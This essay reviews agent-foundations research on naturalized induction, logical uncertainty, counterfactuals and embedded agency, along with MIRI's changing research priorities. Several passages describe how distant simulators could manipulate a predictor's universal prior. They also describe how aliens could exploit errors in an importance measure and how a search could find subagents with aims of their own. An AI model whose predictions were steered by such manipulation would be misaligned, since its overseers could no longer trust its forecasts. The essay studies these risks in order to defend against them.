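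Christiano agreed that this removes one advantage but not the gain from aiming at important decisions. The size of the remaining advantage matters for safety because Kosoy hopes to use confidence thresholds, where an AI stops and asks for help if its leading hypotheses disagree. Christiano pointed out that this fails if the honest hypothesis has less than about a billionth of the weight, so it must be within about 30 bits of the simulators' hypothesis. Kosoy's argument also depends on a prior over physicalist hypotheses that is still undefined.

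In a separate discussion, Kosoy sketched a prior that keeps bridge rules but lets them be very complicated, as long as they are quick to run. It draws the physics from Solomonoff's prior and then draws the bridge rule as a random finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Since every hypothesis is allowed a complicated rule, she expected simulators to gain nothing from a short one.

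Christiano had tried something similar and found a way to exploit it. The physics could be a tiny program that runs every possible computation, and a complicated bridge rule could pick out the one that fits the data. Almost all the complexity would then be in the bridge rule, which the prior isn't supposed to penalize. Kosoy answered that the prior does in effect penalize it, because picking out a program of $n$ bits requires about $n$ states of the automaton to have the right connections by chance. In an automaton with $m$ states, the probability of this is roughly $m^{-n}$. With 1,000 states and a 100-bit program, that is 10<sup>−300</sup>, whereas Solomonoff's prior would give the program about 10<sup>−30</sup>.

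This answers the exploit, but the same calculation seems to count against honest bridge rules. A rule for reading a camera's pixels from the motions of atoms presumably also needs many particular states. Unless many different automata could implement that rule, its probability is also tiny, and a simulator with a simpler rule still has a higher probability. Christiano worried more broadly that an intelligent adversary could exploit any small mistake in a hand-written prior. He would prefer a predictor that can infer whatever the simulators have inferred, including which decisions are important, and correct itself accordingly.

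### What a location is worth

A theory of logical uncertainty would not remove the problem by itself. Wentworth did not know whether logical inductors have a version of Solomonoff's guarantee that still holds when the world contains the predictor. Even if they do, a limit on total error would still permit a few disastrous errors. Christiano noted that an agent that uses mathematics to estimate features of the universal prior would be open to similar manipulation. Better handling of logical uncertainty could even make the problem worse, because a reasoner that can estimate the results of computations it has no time to run might form a fairly precise opinion about what distant simulators want. A reasoner with no idea what they want has no reason to favour one prediction over another because of them.

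A naturalized prior would correct the mistake that Wyeth describes, but the reasoners in Taylor's zoos are just as embedded as the reasoner on Earth. A designer needs some reason to give Earth's location more weight in order to favour the reasoner there. Taylor considered weighting each inductor by how much of the universe its users' decisions affect. She was pessimistic about this because aliens could exploit any error in the measure, for example by giving their zoos control of a region that the measure wrongly counts as valuable.

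Matolcsi argues that an agent should weight the situations it might be in by how much its decision matters in each, as well as by how probable each is. In his story, an honest oracle must predict whether humanity's president will be glad, ten years later, to have fought a war or to have given in to an alien demand. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of millions of simulations whose makers reward giving in, so it predicts that the president will be glad to have given in. Its probabilities may be reasonable, but a real war decides the fate of many planets, while a simulated one affects only a short computation. If there are a million simulations for each real case, and the real case matters a billion times more than each simulation, the agent should still act as though it were in the real one.

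A commenter on Taylor's post similarly argued that an agent with the right goals would weight each place correctly without a separate measure of importance. But the commenter also saw that an agent that has to learn those goals by watching a person needs to predict that person, and simulators can corrupt the predictions. Matolcsi's solution therefore works only for an agent that already knows what it values and what its choice would affect in each place, which requires a specification of its goals and a theory of counterfactuals.

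## Which problem has to be solved first

An agent that weights its possible locations by what its choice would affect needs a theory of counterfactuals. Updateless decision theory needs a prior over universes, and a reasoner that cannot run its own hypotheses needs probabilities for calculations it has not finished. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these links about which problem to start with. Bensinger described naturalized induction as only one of several angles on the problem of priors, with others such as logical uncertainty and the stability of an agent's beliefs when it modifies itself. Others argued that nobody could solve one of the problems, or even state it properly, without first making progress on another.

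### Does induction inside the world need logical uncertainty?

In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that a theory of logical uncertainty "seems necessary" both for formalizing naturalized induction and for a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. Their reason was that an embedded reasoner cannot work out everything that follows from its hypotheses about the world.

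This shows what a reasoner needs to predict, but it is less convincing about what a theorist needs to define good prediction. Suppose the world prints a distant digit of π, and a predictor gives the correct digit a probability of 10%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, it loses about 3.3 bits, whether it didn't know what the world was computing or knew but had no time to work out the digit. A scorer who can run the world doesn't have to distinguish these cases. In 2015, Soares lacked a set of worlds that contain the predictor, a way to find the predictor in them, and weights for those worlds, none of which is a probability for a mathematical claim.

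Later work supports the distinction. Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor defined in 2015, has hypotheses that include agents like itself, and its oracle takes the place of a theory of logical uncertainty. An agent with limited computing power would still need such a theory, but an idealized standard, which Soares expected to be uncomputable anyway, can come first.

Logical uncertainty does not depend on naturalized induction. Garrabrant and his colleagues built logical induction without placing the reasoner in the physical world. This made logical uncertainty a convenient place to start, since researchers could work on it without waiting for results on other problems.

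### Does acting need counterfactuals first?

The agenda's claim that counterfactuals need logical uncertainty is harder to defend. The agent that takes five dollars instead of ten has the full source code and plenty of time, so better probabilities would not help it. Benson-Tilsen's agent, which has a halting oracle, reliably gets the best outcome for which a proof exists without using probabilities. Garrabrant's agent takes the five dollars every day, even though its market's probabilities meet the logical induction criterion. An agent that cannot finish its proofs will need some theory of logical uncertainty, but that theory alone will not be enough.

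Soares divided the problem of realistic world-models in two, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*. In the induction problem, an agent has to infer from its senses which universe contains and computes it. In the interaction problem, it has to achieve goals in that universe. He held that the interaction problem needs counterfactuals, because scoring an agent's choices requires knowing what else it could have done.

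Orseau and Ring's measure seems to avoid this problem. Their engineers compare different pieces of initial code, so they don't need to work out what the same code would have achieved by acting differently. In a simple world made of a grid of cells, they can make the comparison by putting a different patch of cells into the grid and running it again.

The engineers' method fails when the world contains copies. Suppose the grid has two patches that play the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, and both currently hold code that cooperates. The engineers test a new candidate by swapping it into one patch and leaving the other alone. A cooperating candidate scores 2 and a defecting one scores 3, so they choose the defector. If their factory then fills both patches with the winning code, each patch scores 1. To rank the candidates correctly, the engineers would have to suppose that the second patch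 changes along with the first, and deciding when to suppose this is the problem of logical counterfactuals again. So Soares was right about worlds that contain copies or good predictors of the agent, but in other worlds the engineers don't need to solve that problem.

### A separate debt

Yudkowsky listed the prior over universes among the problems that updateless decision theory leaves open. Suppose "left" is worth 10 in world A and nothing in world B, while "right" is worth nothing in A and 10 in B. An updateless agent that gives A a weight of 0.7 chooses "left" and one that gives it 0.3 chooses "right", but both follow the theory. A theory of logical uncertainty does not determine which weight to use either. The limiting prices of a logical inductor form a universal prior over observations, but the weights depend on the order in which the designer lists the traders. Yudkowsky's claim holds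 unless Dai is right that the weights only express what an agent cares about.

Kosoy has since given a reason to think that this problem is also the most dangerous one to leave unsolved. Writing about what learning could mean for a physicalist agent, she points out that an agent cannot in general learn about the physical universe by trial, because some errors are traps from which it never recovers. With ample computing resources it can learn mathematics, as long as its calculations have no side effects. The agent can therefore improve a bad first guess about a long calculation by calculating further, but if it wrongly guesses that a falling anvil won't harm it, it may be destroyed before it can correct the mistake.

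If she is right, designers can let the agent learn some of its mathematical beliefs from experience but must choose its prior about physics much more carefully. That argument is about importance and does not settle which problem has to be solved first. The condition about side effects also matters, because in the Heating Up game the act of calculating is itself the trap.

### The case for solving them together

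*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* rejects the idea that one problem has to be solved before the others. Its hypotheses range over computations and physical states jointly. Kosoy argues that they have to, because the bridge transform gives a reasoner useful information only if the reasoner is still uncertain what the programs, including its own code, will output.

Any theory that locates the agent in the world by what depends on its code will have this structure, including Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory. Bensinger's bridge hypotheses don't have it, because Cai can guess that a black tile looks cyan and check the guess against the colours it sees, without asking what would happen if its code returned something else. A researcher who accepts the extra bits that a bridge adds to a hypothesis can therefore work on induction separately. Kosoy's claim is best read as a consequence of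 choosing to derive the bridge, which is attractive but optional.

Demski and Garrabrant took a similar view of the whole field in a series of posts in 2018 and a survey in 2019. Their embedded agent, Emmy, has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

These four features lead to four areas of research:

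- Decision theory includes logical counterfactuals.
- Embedded world-models include logical uncertainty and the question of where in the world an observer is.
- Robust delegation is about building a more intelligent successor that an agent can trust.
- Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's own parts from working against it.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four features as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, in which case she no longer has well-defined channels. The simulators who try to manipulate Solomonoff's prior are a problem about priors, but they also look like a case of subsystem alignment, where a search through a rich enough space finds agents with aims of their own. The survey mentions induction as one kind of search worth studying for this reason.

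Problems can be connected without having to be solved together, and Demski and Garrabrant go on to treat them one at a time. A better argument for their view comes from attempts to combine separate solutions. Updateless decision theory needs a fixed prior that the agent can go back to, and a logical inductor does not have one. The survey calls the missing combination "logical updatelessness" and lists it as an open problem. Each theory is probably the best available answer to its own question, but at least one may have to change before they fit together. Someone who had required them to fit from the start might have built something different.

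### Tractability

There may also be a more practical reason for the order of work: people may have been drawn to logical uncertainty because it was tractable. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought were tractable (concrete and open to immediate progress), uncrowded, specifically useful for making AI safe, and too risky to hand over to the AI systems themselves. They applied these criteria to the agenda as a whole and did not rank logical uncertainty above naturalized induction, so this explanation is an inference, though the way they describe the two problems supports it.

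Naturalized induction was stated as a set of open questions, which Soares was still asking in 2015. Work on logical uncertainty could begin with sentences of arithmetic and Gaifman's definition of coherence, so researchers could prove whether a proposed prior was achievable, which they could not do for an idea about bridge hypotheses. For example, Hutter and his colleagues proposed a prior, and within the year Sawin and Demski proved that no algorithm could approximate it.

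The contrast was smaller in 2014 than it looks now. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable in a logical prior". The logical induction criterion appeared only in 2016, together with an algorithm that meets it. People who started on logical uncertainty in 2014 had a formal language to work in but no agreed goal.

Judging by the dates, researchers also didn't follow the supposed dependencies. Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, Barasz and colleagues published their cooperating programs in 2014, and reflective AIXI followed in 2015. All of this came before logical induction, although work on counterfactuals and naturalized induction supposedly had to wait for a theory of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein granted that one of their topics, how an agent can reason about successors more intelligent than itself, might seem premature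 without such a theory. They replied that working on it could reveal what kind of logically uncertain reasoning agents need.

Researchers seem to have gotten results where they already had tools, mainly proof theory and the mathematics of AIXI. They had no such tool for linking physics to perception until Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform appeared in 2021.

### Where the work went

According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it worked mainly on different, engineering-heavy research directions, so the survey of embedded agency came out after MIRI's priorities had shifted. By 2024 its top priorities were policy and communications.

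In June of that year, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter speaking for MIRI wrote that they were glad the work existed, but that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Another commenter found this puzzling because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and the point of a halt would be to gain time for this kind of research.

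In these statements, MIRI's leaders make a judgement about time and do not blame the choice of starting point. The same judgement would have applied to a team that had spent the decade on bridge hypotheses. According to MIRI (2025), its main technical focus ended in about 2022, although it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he would continue much the same research. He is mainly interested in when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its important properties, and more broadly in when one intelligence can trust another. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes two resulting papers. The first treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are known with certainty. The second assumes that any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation,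 which is much closer to the anvil problem. Demski also has hopes for Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which might help define notions such as agency so that they survive a change in the agent's picture of the world. Soares's diamond maximizer needs something like this when its model of physics turns out to be wrong.

Kosoy leads a small group called CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Her programme, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) reviews, includes a hypothetical method that uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to get an AI to learn its user's values and act on them. Kosoy's list of posts shows two new papers in 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Judging by their titles, both are about general learning theory, where physicalism has its largest gap. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked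 for money to hire a third researcher, but the funding page shows that she raised none.

Wyeth and Hutter return to AIXI for a different reason. They regard infra-Bayesian physicalism and updateless decision theory as more extreme departures, and think that researchers have seriously neglected the most direct change, which is to let AIXI's prior cover its own actions. MIRI's researchers had developed reflective AIXI because they presumed that this simple change would fail. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that Orseau and Ring's most radical model is useful, because although it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, it assumes so little that theorists may not be able to derive much from it. They choose instead to start from the existing theorems and find out exactly which ones fail.

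The field is still small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a conference of about 35 people in March 2026. Its topics included decision theory, logical induction, and abstractions and world models, but naturalized induction did not appear under that name. In *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organizers of a 2026 alignment seminar call their field "pre-paradigmatic" and say that researchers have not yet stated the core problems satisfactorily. Soares had the same difficulty stating the problem of naturalized induction in 2015.

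### Whether anyone needs the theory

Some of Bensinger's commenters expected a sufficiently capable learner to learn a workable model of itself from data. If they are right, it does not matter which problem is solved first.

Soares and Fallenstein concede much of this. They accept that in many fields the application came before the theory, and that flawed methods of counterfactual reasoning seem powerful enough to support systems smarter than people. But they object that good performance does not explain why a system's beliefs are reliable, or when they will stop being so. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit produced the required output, but presumably it would have failed without those computers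 nearby. A learner's model of itself might depend on some feature of its training in the same way.

The sceptic can reply that the circuit should be tested in more rooms. That is sensible for most beliefs, but it does not work for an agent's beliefs about its own death or about actions it never takes. An agent can have a flawless record and still hold absurd beliefs about either, as AIXI can about its chance of dying and Garrabrant's agent can about the ten-dollar bill. It took theoretical work to show this.

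It is less clear that the theory can supply the missing reliability. Soares and Fallenstein compare their project with Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess as a search through a tree of moves. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from a position. Shannon's tree was far too big to search in full, but programmers could prune it. Nobody has yet simplified a logical inductor or a bridge transform into something a designer could use to check a real learner's model of itself.

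A cruder test, which requires no theory of priors, is already possible. One could show a learner many wrecked machines of its own make and see whether it then avoids what wrecked them. However, a learner that passed might still fail to avoid a danger it had never seen destroy a machine.
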